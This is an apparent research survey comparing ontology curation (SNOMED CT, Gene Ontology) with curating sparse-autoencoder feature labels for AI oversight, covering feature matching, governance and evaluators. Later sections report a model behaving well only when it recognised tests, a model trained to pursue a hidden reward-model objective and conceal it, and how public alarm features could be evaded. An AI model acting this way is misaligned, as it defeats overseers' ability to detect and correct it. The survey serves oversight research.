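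The Gene Ontology used to merge redundant terms, but since 2022 it has retired them instead, with a pointer to a direct replacement where one exists. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Gene Ontology Consortium, 2026) describes the retirement of the term "methylated histone binding". Histones are proteins that package DNA, and cells mark them with small chemical groups such as methyl. The term recorded that a protein binds to a marked histone, but not why. Some proteins bind to add or remove marks, while others read existing marks. The consortium added separate terms for these activities. Software couldn't determine from the old term which new one applied, and curators reviewed more than 2,000 annotations by hand for this and related terms.

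The rule that meanings never change has exceptions. SNOMED International's *Non-Conformance to Editorial Policy* allows editors to rename one concept to "iron and/or iron compound" without retiring it, while acknowledging that this technically changes its meaning. Editors also take a concept's meaning from its fully specified name, not its formal definition, so osteoarthritis could keep its code when they redefined it as partly inflammatory. A doctor reading an old record would understand the code as before, but the classifier would put it in a different place in the hierarchy.

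### Rates of change and broken searches

Between November 2022 and July 2025, the Gene Ontology added 768 terms and retired 4,173, about 10% of those it had at the start. It retired 13% of its terms for molecular functions, but only 2% of those for parts of the cell. The total has continued to fall, from 39,906 terms in July 2025 to 38,560 in Gene Ontology's *March 2026 GO Release* and 38,263 in June. SNOMED CT has accumulated retired concepts over decades and now has about 38 of them for every 100 concepts in the edition.

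These changes can alter the results of a study. The Gene Ontology Consortium warns that a new release may affect enrichment analysis, a standard test of which terms are unusually common in a set of genes. Hao and colleagues used SNOMED CT to search patient records for arthritis of the knee. Their search left out osteoarthritis, which SNOMED CT has classified as a kind of arthritis since its November 2024 edition. Based on their data, the same search of the same records should now return about fourteen times as many patients.

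A saved search can also lose its starting point. SNOMED International announced in its *2026 Early Visibility Release Notifications* (2026) that it would retire "disorder of labor / delivery" in favour of clearer concepts, including one for disorders of the mother alone. A retired concept has nothing below it in the hierarchy, so anyone whose search starts from that one has to choose another.

Researchers can save a search as a list of codes or as a rule, such as "this concept and everything below it". A list misses concepts that curators add later, but a rule usually includes them automatically. *SNOMED CT Concept Hierarchies for Computable Clinical Phenotypes* concludes that rules stay accurate through many updates but may need a clinician's review when they include only some of a concept's children.

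Software can break even when no concept changes. In June 2026, the Gene Ontology renamed and moved its annotation files, and its notice *Important: File URLs and Names Have Changed* (2026) warned that scripts using the old addresses would stop working after September.

### Keeping an SAE when the model changes

Cimino's rules alone can't keep feature numbers stable, because each new SAE numbers its features from scratch. The easiest way to preserve numbers and labels is to keep using the old SAE, which can work if the model has changed only a little.

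*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested this on models after pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero to make it cheaper to run. One method removed the smallest weights. Another, called Wanda, also considers how much activity passes through each weight. The researchers then applied Google's existing SAEs to the pruned models:

| Model | Weights removed | Variance left unexplained | Active features per token |
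|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 1.1% | 11.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, Wanda | 2.4% | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, smallest | 7.7% | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 26.7% | 89.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30%, Wanda | 28.3% | 93.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30%, smallest | 36.9% | 52.9 |

After Wanda pruning, the old SAEs worked nearly as well as before, but removing the smallest weights from Gemma 3 cut the number of active features by more than half, so some alarms could have stopped working without anyone noticing. These results are also averages, which don't show whether any particular feature still responds to its concept.

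Larger changes to a model are harder to handle. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studied the weights that turn a model's final activity into predictions, using versions of Pythia-160M saved during training. An SAE trained on the last version failed on early ones. A single dictionary trained across many versions succeeded and kept the same feature numbers throughout, but it needed extra parameters for each version.

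### Matching old features to new ones

If the old SAE no longer works, someone has to find out which new features correspond to the old ones. Comparing their directions by cosine similarity takes the least compute. This makes sense when the new model began as a copy of the old one, because further training may leave many directions roughly unchanged. A model trained from scratch has its own coordinates, so two features for the same concept could point in unrelated directions. If the two models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, cosine similarity isn't defined.

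Activations are easier to compare between models. Researchers run both on the same text and look for features that activate in the same places. *Features have life history. And we should care* does this for successive versions of a model during training, choosing the one-to-one pairing *M* that makes the total similarity as high as possible:

$$\max_M \sum_{(u,v)\in M} r(a_u, a_v)$$

Here *a_u* and *a_v* are the activations of an old and a new feature on the same samples, and *r* measures their similarity. The method accepts a pair only if *r* is at least 0.5. An unmatched feature that has stopped activating counts as dead, and a newly active one without a match counts as born. The method considers only features that activate on at least 0.5% of the samples. A feature for nerve agents would probably never meet that threshold, although an overseer would particularly want to track it.

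Other methods use optimal transport, which measures how much one distribution must be rearranged to become another. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes earlier work that applied this to the model activity associated with each feature and then chose the nearest match. Choosing the nearest feature always produces a match, even when the new inventory has no real counterpart, so this approach also needs a cutoff.

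A third approach trains one dictionary on several models at once. In a *crosscoder*, each feature has a single activation strength but a separate direction in each model:

$$\hat{x}^{(m)} = b^{(m)} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{(m)}$$

The direction *d_i* and the constant *b* differ between models, but the strength *f_i(x)* is the same for every model *m*, so one label can serve for all of them. A feature whose direction has almost zero length in one model contributes almost nothing there. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses crosscoders to track features as a model learns new tasks. But a crosscoder covers only the models in its training data. When the next model comes out, its owner has to extend the crosscoder or train another, and starting afresh would bring back the numbering problem.

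Two features whose activations match well may still do different things. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares the effects of switching off features in separately trained SAEs. Anyone reusing a label for steering would need this kind of test.

### How many features survive

The clearest count of features that survive fine-tuning comes from small models. In *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (2024), researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model called BabyPython on the programming language Lua and another on simple stories. They counted a feature as surviving if its activations correlated above 0.8 with those of a feature in the new model. Most of the original features disappeared, and only 959 survived in either copy. When the researchers merged the two copies, they could trace 1,210 of the merged model's features back to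 at least one copy. Of these, 481 came from BabyPython, and the other 729 had appeared during fine-tuning.

These figures probably overstate how much the models changed. Each model had its own SAE, and two SAEs can differ considerably even when trained on the same model. A fair test would also train a second SAE on the unchanged model and count how many features reappear. The models were also tiny by current standards, so the figures are weak evidence of what happens when a company updates a chatbot.

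Errors can build up over several updates. Suppose a feature in version 2 has a correlation of 0.8 with one in version 1, and a feature in version 3 has a correlation of 0.8 with the one in version 2. On the same text, the correlation between versions 1 and 3 could be as low as

$$0.8 \times 0.8 - \sqrt{1-0.8^2}\,\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.28$$

Each step would pass the test, yet the label could end up on a feature that does something quite different. This is the drift in meaning that Cimino's rule is supposed to prevent. To catch it, an auditor would have to compare each new feature with the original one as well as with its immediate predecessor.

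SNOMED CT's different types of pointer would help record uncertain matches. If a San Francisco feature splits into eleven in a larger SAE, "same as" would be wrong for each, but "possibly equivalent to" would show that an old alert could correspond to any of the eleven. A feature without a good match should have no pointer, and its label should be retired with it.

### Using features to match ontologies

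SAE features can also help with the older problem of matching entries in different ontologies. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, had a language model read each entry along with some of its context, such as related statements in the same ontology. They recorded which SAE features were active on the entry's name and how strongly. They then gave each feature *f* a weight based on how many of the *N* entries activated it:

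$$\text{weight}_f = \max\left(0,\ \log \frac{N}{1 + \text{entries that activate } f}\right)$$

With 10,000 entries, a feature that activates on all of them has a weight of zero, while one that activates on only nine has a weight of about 6.9. The method matches each entry with the entry in the other ontology whose weighted features are most similar.

The table gives average scores for Gemma 2 9B. Each entry scores 1 if the correct match comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

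| Task | Names only | Model's raw activity | Features, unweighted | Features, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI Thesaurus to Disease Ontology | 0.779 | 0.701 | 0.696 | 0.817 |
| Mouse anatomy to human anatomy | 0.734 | 0.812 | 0.801 | 0.886 |
| Chinese conference terms to English | 0.230 | 0.650 | 0.404 | 0.754 |

The weighting is essential because one feature, labelled "mathematical or programming notation", activates on 99% of ordinary tokens, and without weighting it was among the five largest contributors to nearly every correct match. With weighting, the Chinese word for "fee" matched "fee for conference" mainly through a feature for fees and payment structures. Comparisons of inventories or ontologies by overall similarity will probably have the same problem, because features common to every entry can hide the few that distinguish one entry from another.

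The advantage over simpler methods isn't always large. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored no higher than name matching on the NCI Thesaurus task. Yang and colleagues also didn't compare it with specialised ontology-matching software. Every entry in their tests had a correct match, but in practice many entries have none or several, and the software has to detect these cases.

Merging many lists makes false links more harmful. Yang and colleagues tested this on 489 mathematical problems, each written in four formal languages. They linked two statements only if each was the other's best match. On average, 98.3% of the links were correct, but they covered only 64% of the statements, leaving 758 groups instead of 489. Accepting more links would join more groups that belong together, but a single false link can combine two different problems and everything linked to them.

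Reich and colleagues' network avoids some of this by choosing one standard concept for each meaning and mapping other vocabularies to it. For example, the SNOMED CT code for atrial fibrillation is the standard, and codes from two versions of the International Classification of Diseases are mapped to it. Linking 136 vocabularies directly to one another would take 9,180 sets of mappings, compared with 135 if they all used one of them as the standard. Even so, only 66.8% of the network's source concepts are mapped to a standard concept.

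An overseer could similarly keep a list of concepts, such as "pretending to be less capable", and map each model's features to it. Each concept would have a permanent identifier, so a new model would need only new mappings. The entries could also serve as shared text for comparing two SAEs, although Yang and colleagues didn't test this. The list would be less useful for finding problems that nobody had thought to include.

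### Release cycles and records for an audit

Ontologies change often but gradually. SNOMED International publishes every month, while the US edition comes out only in March and September (National Library of Medicine, 2026). The September 2026 US edition uses international content from July, and a hospital can keep using it until the next one arrives. Feature labels can't lag behind a new model in this way. Google's researchers published SAEs for Gemma 2 in 2024 and Gemma 3 in 2025, and by 2026 Grandien and colleagues were studying Gemma 4. If a new generation arrives roughly every year, the old model's labels may have little value by the time an auditor has checked them. Monitoring a new model from its first day also requires new mappings before its release.

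Reproducing an old finding requires the exact version of everything it was based on. NCTS's *SNOMED CT-AU 31 July 2026 release note* (2026) gives users of the Australian edition a string to record that identifies the edition and its date. Gene Ontology (2026) archives each release with a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Recording only a date is risky because dates can be misprinted. The Gene Ontology Consortium's paper misprints the year of its comparison release as 2025, and readers can tell it was 2022 only from the archive address.

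For a finding about features, the auditor would need at least these records:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| The exact model and SAE weights, with checksums | A small update to either can change what a feature responds to |
| The layer, feature number and alarm threshold | The number has no meaning without the first two records |
| The label at the time and the method that produced it | Someone may have relabelled the feature since |
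| The rules for merging features and linking them to parents | They determine which features an alarm covered |
| The test prompts and other text | A different sample may activate different features |
| Any mapping to a later inventory, with match scores | It shows how certain the connection is |

The auditor would also need to run the old model, which its developer may have withdrawn. Saving the model's activity on the audit text would partly substitute for this. Goodfire's recordings for one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking took up about 11 kilobytes per token, so a sample of 10 million tokens would need around 110 gigabytes per layer. With these files, an auditor could recompute which features were active and test a new label against them, but couldn't try a new prompt or see what switching off a feature does.

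## Who maintains large ontologies, at what cost and under what rules

SNOMED International, a not-for-profit organisation whose members are countries and territories, has the authority to correct SNOMED CT. Its *2023 Annual Report* lists 48 members. Their representatives sit in a General Assembly, the organisation's highest authority, while a separate Management Board has legal responsibility for running it. Members also help set each year's projects, according to the organisation's *2025 Annual Work Plan*, but its own editors make the decisions about individual concepts.

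### How a correction reaches SNOMED CT

A doctor who finds an error in SNOMED CT usually reports it to a national release centre, the body that manages SNOMED CT in a member country. SNOMED International's *Change Requests* requires each centre to keep a record of the problems its users report. Centres choose how to collect these reports, and a simple mailing system is enough. They also decide which requests matter only in their own country and pass the others on.

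SNOMED International's *Customer Guidance for Requesting Changes to SNOMED CT* (2024) requires the centre requesting a change to explain its purpose and cite at least one recent, authoritative reference that the editors can read. Wikipedia and patient leaflets don't count, and writing "self-evident" as the justification may get the request rejected. A new concept needs a written definition, and a new drug product must be on sale in more than one member country.

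Other users can vote for a request, but votes don't move it up the queue. Only reports of possible errors get priority. The centre can withdraw a request, but the editors can still make the change if they think it is right.

The editors acknowledge each request within seven working days and consider requests in two batches a year. For example, requests that arrived between 16 April and 13 October 2026 are due for consideration by the January 2027 edition, according to SNOMED International's *Change or add to SNOMED CT*. If that edition comes out on the first of the month, a request could wait 11 to 37 weeks and still be on schedule. Complex requests can take longer. SNOMED International's *Service Level Agreement for International CRS* sets a 90% target for considering requests on schedule. The current agreement covers all requests that arrive by the closing date, whereas the previous one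 covered only a minimum of 1,500 of them.

If the editors ask for more information and the centre doesn't reply within 60 days, they close the request and the centre can't appeal. The centre can appeal against other rejections by supplying new evidence. Difficult cases go to the Chief Terminologist, whose decision is final.

Overseeing editorial policy at SNOMED International was a part-time job for years. Jim Case joined part-time in 2015, on secondment from the US National Library of Medicine, and stayed on half-time after retiring from the library in 2018 (SNOMED International's *Jim Case*). By June 2026 the organisation was advertising for a full-time Chief Terminologist to be the "definitive authority" on editorial policy (SNOMED International's *Job opportunities*).

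The editors reject a request, even one they agree with, when they already plan to rework the area it concerns. They link it to the larger project and suggest that the submitter follow that instead. Using the rejection rate to judge the quality of requests would therefore count some good ones as bad.

### When two countries add the same concept

Countries that can't wait for the international edition of SNOMED CT can add concepts to their own extensions. The March 2026 US edition added 114 concepts of its own, according to the National Library of Medicine's *March 2026 SNOMED CT US Edition Available for Download* (2026). Argentina's extension has had more than 40,000 concepts.

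Problems arise when two countries need the same concept. If Norway wants one that Australia has already added, it has to ask the Australian centre to propose it for the international edition, where the concept can keep its Australian number. If Norway creates its own copy while it waits, it will have to retire that copy later, by which time hospitals may have recorded it for thousands of patients.

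The international editors don't have to check national extensions for duplicates before they add a new concept. If several countries propose versions of the same concept, the earliest request takes precedence. This rule is quick to apply, but the choice doesn't depend on which version is better defined or appears in more patient records.

SNOMED International has searched the extensions for duplicate terms, and its *Results of Analysis of SNOMED CT Extensions* gives two likely explanations for them. Two countries may have created much the same content, which suggests that it wasn't specific to either, or a concept may have entered the international edition after a country had already added it. In the second case, the national centre has extra maintenance to do unless there is a process for promoting its concept to the international edition.

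### Staff, money and backlogs

The most complete set of figures for SNOMED International is from 2023. Endole's *International Health Terminology Standards Development Organisation*, a company-data page under the organisation's legal name, lists 50 employees for that year and 49 for 2024.

| SNOMED International, 2023 | |
|---|---|
| Active concepts | 364,488 |
| Concepts added | 7,965 |
| Concept changes | 11,226 |
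| Requests received | 4,367 |
| Income | $13.2 million |
| Spending before tax | $13.8 million |
| Employees | 50 |

This is about 7,300 concepts per employee. The number per curator must be higher, because the 50 employees include people who work on finance, software and communications. If half the employees edited concepts, each curator would be responsible for about 14,600.

Outside organisations also do much of the work. Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare organisation, contributed 1,718 concepts in 2023, equal to more than a fifth of all those added that year. It was still a major contributor in 2025, along with Orphanet and the agency that names medical devices, according to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2025 International Edition* (2025). The table does not include the national centres' own staff.

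Spending comes to about $38 per concept per year. This figure includes training courses and conferences but excludes all spending by the national centres and outside contributors, so it is an imprecise estimate of what curation costs.

At 11,226 changes a year, changing every concept once would take 32 years. Many concepts need no change, and the editors presumably check some without changing them. But a problem that affects the whole ontology could take decades to fix at this rate if people had to correct each entry separately.

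SNOMED International reports that it completed 95% of the requests it received in 2023, but not how many led to a change. The Australian Digital Health Agency's *Requirements for External Editors of SNOMED CT International Release* says that the ontology's size can delay both the changes users request and fixes for problems that editors have found themselves. One response has been to let outsiders edit the international edition directly once they meet requirements for training, experience and certification.

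Finding errors is often easier than getting them corrected. In *An Automated Approach for Identifying Erroneous IS-A Relations in SNOMED CT*, Hu, Shi and colleagues produced a list of 52 suspicious links in about 20 minutes of computing, and a physician confirmed that 41 were wrong. But Hao and colleagues found that many confirmed errors stay in the ontology for years.

Part of the reason may be that nobody has the job of turning research into repairs. SNOMED International's *Quality Assurance Published Papers Roundup* warns of a possible "disconnect" between research on ontology quality and the checks the organisation applies. It describes a project to track this research and work out which measures are worth adopting. The project has one named team member, no shared documents and the status "In Progress".

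Money is another constraint. SNOMED International went from a surplus of $1.9 million in 2022 to a deficit of $0.5 million in 2023, even though six countries joined that year. Income fell by 6% while spending rose by 12%. According to Endole, turnover in pounds fell by another 5% in 2024, but the organisation had £11.2 million in the bank, so it was in no immediate danger.

### The Gene Ontology and the OBO Foundry

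Some ontologies in biology are run more openly. The Gene Ontology Consortium is a group of research databases that depend heavily on public grants, especially from the US National Institutes of Health. Anyone with a free account can propose a change on its public issue tracker, where editors and biologists discuss it. Outsiders can therefore read why an editor rejected an earlier proposal before making a similar one.

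The OBO Foundry publishes shared principles for many independent biological ontologies, including the Gene Ontology. Each ontology should have an open licence, permanent identifiers, written definitions and a named person responsible for it. Software checks the ontologies against some of these principles and shows the results on a public dashboard. Compliance is voluntary, and the Foundry can't edit an ontology that doesn't comply.

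| | SNOMED International | Gene Ontology Consortium | OBO Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can propose a change | National centres and other authorised users | Anyone, on a public tracker | Anyone, usually on the tracker of the ontology concerned |
| Who decides | The organisation's editors | The consortium's editors | Each ontology's maintainers |
| How a dispute ends | Appeal, with the Chief Terminologist deciding | Discussion among editors and experts | Negotiation between maintainers |
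| How users report errors | Through their national centre | On the tracker or to a help desk | To the ontology's maintainers |

The number of entries per curator would be misleading for both the Gene Ontology and the OBO Foundry. The Gene Ontology has only about a tenth as many terms as SNOMED CT, but its curators spend much of their time deciding which terms apply to which genes, and many of them work for the member databases. The OBO Foundry's ontologies each have their own staff and volunteers.

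Reliance on grants makes this system fragile. The Arabidopsis Information Resource, which curates gene functions for the plant that geneticists study most, lost its main US government grant and began charging for subscriptions in 2013. Its curators kept working, but the formerly free resource now depended on universities and companies being willing to pay. A feature inventory would find it harder to support itself this way because it has so few users.

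### Language models as curators

Language models could take over some of this work. SNOMED International is adopting AI across the organisation, according to its announcement *2025 Annual Report Captures Key Activities and Achievements* (2026), which gives no accuracy figures.

Biologists have published more. In *Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Toro, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues had language models write definitions and relations for new terms in ten ontologies. Most of the relations were right, though those derived by a logical classifier were right slightly more often. Experts found the definitions acceptable but preferred the ones people had written. The reviewers who were most confident in their knowledge of a subject were the best at spotting flaws. Using non-specialists to save money on review would therefore let plausible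 mistakes through.

In *GeneAgent*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) had a model audit its own work. The system proposes a biological process that a set of genes might share, breaks its explanation into separate claims, and checks each against expert-curated databases. Human experts reviewed 132 claims and agreed with 92% of the system's verdicts. An auditor with the same accuracy would make about 350 wrong decisions on SNOMED International's 4,367 requests. The real number could be much lower, because the two tasks are quite different and today's models are considerably stronger, but someone would still have to find the mistakes.

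Proposing changes faster won't help much if the rules for accepting them stay the same. SNOMED International accepts at most 150 requests of the same type from one submitter in each half-yearly window and rejects the rest. A single submitter would therefore need 22 windows, or 11 years, to submit the 3,228 missing links that the name-substitution program suggested.

Submitters can send larger batches by a separate route, but they have to negotiate this with staff first, and the changes may need testing for their effects on the rest of the ontology and on clinical use. The cap is a reasonable way to share the editors' time among 48 members. It also means that if a language model drafted 100,000 good corrections overnight, most of them would have to wait.

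Feature labels are better suited to automation than ontology entries, because software can test them. A model can draft a new label, test whether it predicts the feature's activity better than the old one, and replace the old one if it does, without an editor. People would review a random sample of the replacements and every change to a label that an alarm or a safety claim depends on.

### Who could do this for a private inventory

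When an AI company keeps its feature inventory private, its own staff propose the labels, choose between them and handle any complaints, and outsiders might not know that a label has changed. SNOMED International also has the final say over its own ontology, but it answers to countries whose hospitals suffer if the ontology is wrong. An AI company, by contrast, is judging labels that could make its own product look bad.

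The nearest thing to outside oversight is the access companies give independent evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

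OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company has agreements with the AI safety evaluator Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire, METR, and Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

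The reported terms of these agreements don't mention feature inventories or labels. Employee-like access might well let METR's staff look at Anthropic's labels, and Goodfire would be an obvious choice to examine OpenAI's. But nothing in the reported terms provides a right to test a label, dispute it or get an answer.

METR's earlier work for Anthropic illustrates what evidence evaluators have had. For a 2025 pilot review, METR received unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) included five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such evidence is useful for checking an argument, but checking a feature's label requires the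 ability to run chosen text through the model, see which features activate, and switch some of them off.

METR's six staff couldn't curate a feature inventory themselves. The largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet has 11.7 million live features, or nearly two million per person, while SNOMED International has about 7,300 concepts per employee. But METR's staff could do the job of a national release centre. They would collect reports of suspicious labels, reject the weak reports, submit the rest to the AI company, and keep their own record of what happened to each.

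Suppose such an evaluator finds a feature labelled "progress summaries" and suspects that it really detects the model concealing failed work. Under SNOMED International's rules, the owner would decide. With features, the evaluator and the company can instead agree on a test. They would collect honest summaries, dishonest summaries, and examples of concealment without a summary, then see which activate the feature. The evaluator should choose at least half of the texts, since the company could otherwise pick examples that favour its label.

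Other disputes, such as whether to count the eleven San Francisco features as one entry, have no such test. The company could decide those, provided the evaluator can publish an objection. The right to publish matters more than a formal appeal, because any internal appeal would end with someone whose employer wants to release the model.

Reports of errors in feature labels are harder to arrange. A hospital that uses SNOMED CT can see the faulty entry, but a customer whose AI model behaves strangely sees only the behaviour, so the company or an evaluator would have to work out which features were involved and whether their labels were wrong. In a July 2026 post, METR outlines how outside researchers could investigate misaligned behaviour after an incident, including the access they might need. Such an investigation would be a good time to check labels, though it comes after the harm.

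A public issue tracker like the Gene Ontology's would probably reveal too much, because anyone who knew exactly which features set off an alarm could look for ways to avoid it. A company could still publish how many label disputes it received, how long they took to resolve and how many led to a change, without naming the features. This would be a fairly demanding standard, since SNOMED International publishes less about its own requests.

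To keep the inventory secret, it would also be safer for evaluators to examine it on the company's own systems and take away only their findings and a checksum of the version they examined. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's infrastructure systematically. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but a copy of a frontier model's safety labels held there would be an attractive target.

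Funding looks like less of an obstacle for AI oversight than for the ontologies. By August 2026, METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, more than five times SNOMED International's income for 2023. But that money has to pay for many other projects, including capability tests and incident investigations, and none of it is earmarked for reading labels.

With four evaluators, OpenAI could also run into the same problem SNOMED CT has with national extensions. Apollo Research might label a feature "deception" while Goodfire labels it "role-play", each for good reasons within its own scope. If they kept separate lists, neither would know about the disagreement. They could avoid this by attaching their labels to the same feature numbers in the same version of the SAE. When two labels conflict, keeping both until someone tests them would be better than favoring whichever was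 filed first.

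## How much of the inventory oversight needs

Nobody has curated a feature inventory with millions of entries, but overseers already use models' internal activity to detect, investigate and change behaviour. They mostly rely on a few directions chosen for the task, and some newer tools use no features. Whether overseers need a large inventory depends mainly on whether they already know what they are looking for.

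### Known dangers

Someone who wants to detect a known concept, such as instructions for making a weapon, can train a *probe*. This is a simple classifier that reads the model's activity *x* and estimates the probability that the concept is present:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + c)}}$$

Training on labelled examples sets the weights *w* and the offset *c*. SAE training sets a feature's weights to reconstruct the model's activations, so those weights may not fit the concept the monitor needs.

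*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reviews two large comparisons of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with simpler methods. In the first, Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They compared classifiers trained directly on Gemma 2 9B's activity with classifiers trained on the features of an SAE for that model. The SAE classifiers did no better, even when examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. In the second, Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B. Four simpler methods beat the SAE, including probes and asking a language model whether a text contained the concept.

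Peng and colleagues' explanation is that an SAE's reconstruction loses part of the activity, which leaves a classifier with less information. This explanation is incomplete, because discarding irrelevant information sometimes helps a classifier perform better on unfamiliar data. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers expected SAE features to have this advantage, but they report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the features mostly didn't.

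Simple methods have also worked well for steering. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it recognised one. The researchers subtracted a direction for this *evaluation awareness* from the model's activity, and the rate rose to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did not work better.

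These results don't rule out using features to monitor for known dangers. Peng and colleagues cite newer work in which SAEs compare better, especially on cost. A probe also needs labelled examples, which are easy to collect for basketball players but much harder to collect for a model hiding its plans from its developers. But an overseer who has good examples of each danger can monitor for it without an inventory.

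### Naming 69 features out of 2,048

An overseer who prefers features can curate only the ones a task uses. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, did this for prostate cancer, which pathologists grade by the shapes of the glands in the tissue, using patterns numbered 3 to 5. The researchers trained an SAE with 2,048 features on the activity of an image model that had processed thousands of biopsies, and named 69 of the features.

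The 69 features came from training small classifiers, not from reading through the list. Three pathologists had outlined nine kinds of structure on each of 812 tissue samples. For each kind, a classifier learned to predict the outlines from the features, with a penalty that limited how many features it could use. The features it kept were labeled with that structure's name. For example, 24 features together represent cribriform glands, which look like a sieve and often mean a worse outcome.

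Without retraining, the named features detected cribriform glands in biopsies from another hospital with a score of 0.849, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Five of the six sets of features also stayed about as accurate when the researchers repeated the process, including with separately trained SAEs. This is encouraging because individual features often fail to recur between training runs.

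Part of this success comes from the researchers continuing to train the SAE while they fitted the names, which moved the features closer to the pathologists' categories. They also dropped three of the nine structures from the final system because the pathologists had marked them too rarely. An overseer who curated features for AI safety in the same way would probably drop the rare dangers first.

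The 1,979 unnamed features still matter because the network that grades the cancer takes all 2,048 as input. To measure how much it relied on the named ones, Zafeiriou and colleagues set them to zero and counted how many predictions of the corresponding pattern disappeared. The reduction ranged from 49% to 98%, so in the weakest case about half the predictions survived without the named features. Removing random features with similar activity always had a smaller effect. The 69 named features are enough to find cribriform glands, but a doctor who used them to check why the network chose a grade could miss much of the reason.

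### Unknown problems

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful when the concept is what researchers are trying to find. In their example, researchers want to know what makes people click on a headline. A probe can test one idea at a time, such as whether headlines about protests get more clicks. An SAE trained on headlines provides a list of candidates, including protests, economic inequality and memory, and the researchers can pick the features that best predict clicks.

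Investigators of AI behaviour can search in the same way, by ranking features by how much more active they are during an odd behaviour than in ordinary conversations, then labelling the top 50. This avoids labelling millions of features in advance, but it works only if the relevant concept has a feature. Searching for unknown problems may therefore need a large inventory but little curation.

In the best-known test of such a search, begun at Anthropic in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked researchers who didn't know the objective to find it. They first trained the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all *reward models*, the programs that score a model's responses during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained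 the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

Google DeepMind counts the discovery of a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs. Later experiments suggest that success depends on the SAE's training data. Bricken and colleagues gave the investigation to AI agents, which succeeded with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents and failed with one trained on text that didn't.

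*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with tools trained only on general text, including an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which writes a description of the model's activity. An agent succeeded if its report showed that the model knew of the reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon.

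| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the SAE | Effect of adding the NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable help | Agents could find the cause |
| Invented documents and other early training text | No reliable help | No benefit, because search already worked well |
| All training data | No reliable help | Agents succeeded more often |

The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them, so better labels would not have helped. SAEs should do best at this kind of task, a search for an unknown concept. Simple text search did surprisingly well when agents had only the early training text. They often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once. Agents with all the data did worse because they tended to look in the later training data first.

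In Anthropic's audits of its released models, SAE features have also helped to confirm suspicions. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6, researchers asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The researchers traced which active features had contributed most to the answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active since the model read the question, had outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. The model had apparently worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that more than on the tool. Automated tests of behaviour had revealed the problem, and the features helped explain it. The researchers could choose features by their effect on a single answer, so they did not need to go through the inventory.

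### Asking another model what the activity means

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a general-purpose version, meant to answer questions very different from those it was trained on. The oracle is typically a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra weights. It receives that model's activity for each token in place of ordinary text, along with a question such as "Is the model aware that it is being evaluated?"

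An overseer with an oracle can ask about any concept without first finding its feature, but the question can influence the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple changes in wording shifted the scores by as much as 10%. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. Training on a single, narrow set of questions probably made both problems worse.

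An oracle can also fail to report information that is present in a model's activity. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), a study of blind spots for specific concepts, distinguishes between the presence of that information and the oracle's ability to put it into words. If an oracle answers "no", the concept may be absent or the oracle may be unable to describe it.

### Turning activity into text and back

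An NLA needs neither a list nor a question. It consists of two language models. The *verbalizer*, *V*, reads the activity *h* for one token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor*, *R*, reads only those paragraphs and tries to recover the original activity. Training makes the error as small as possible:

$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

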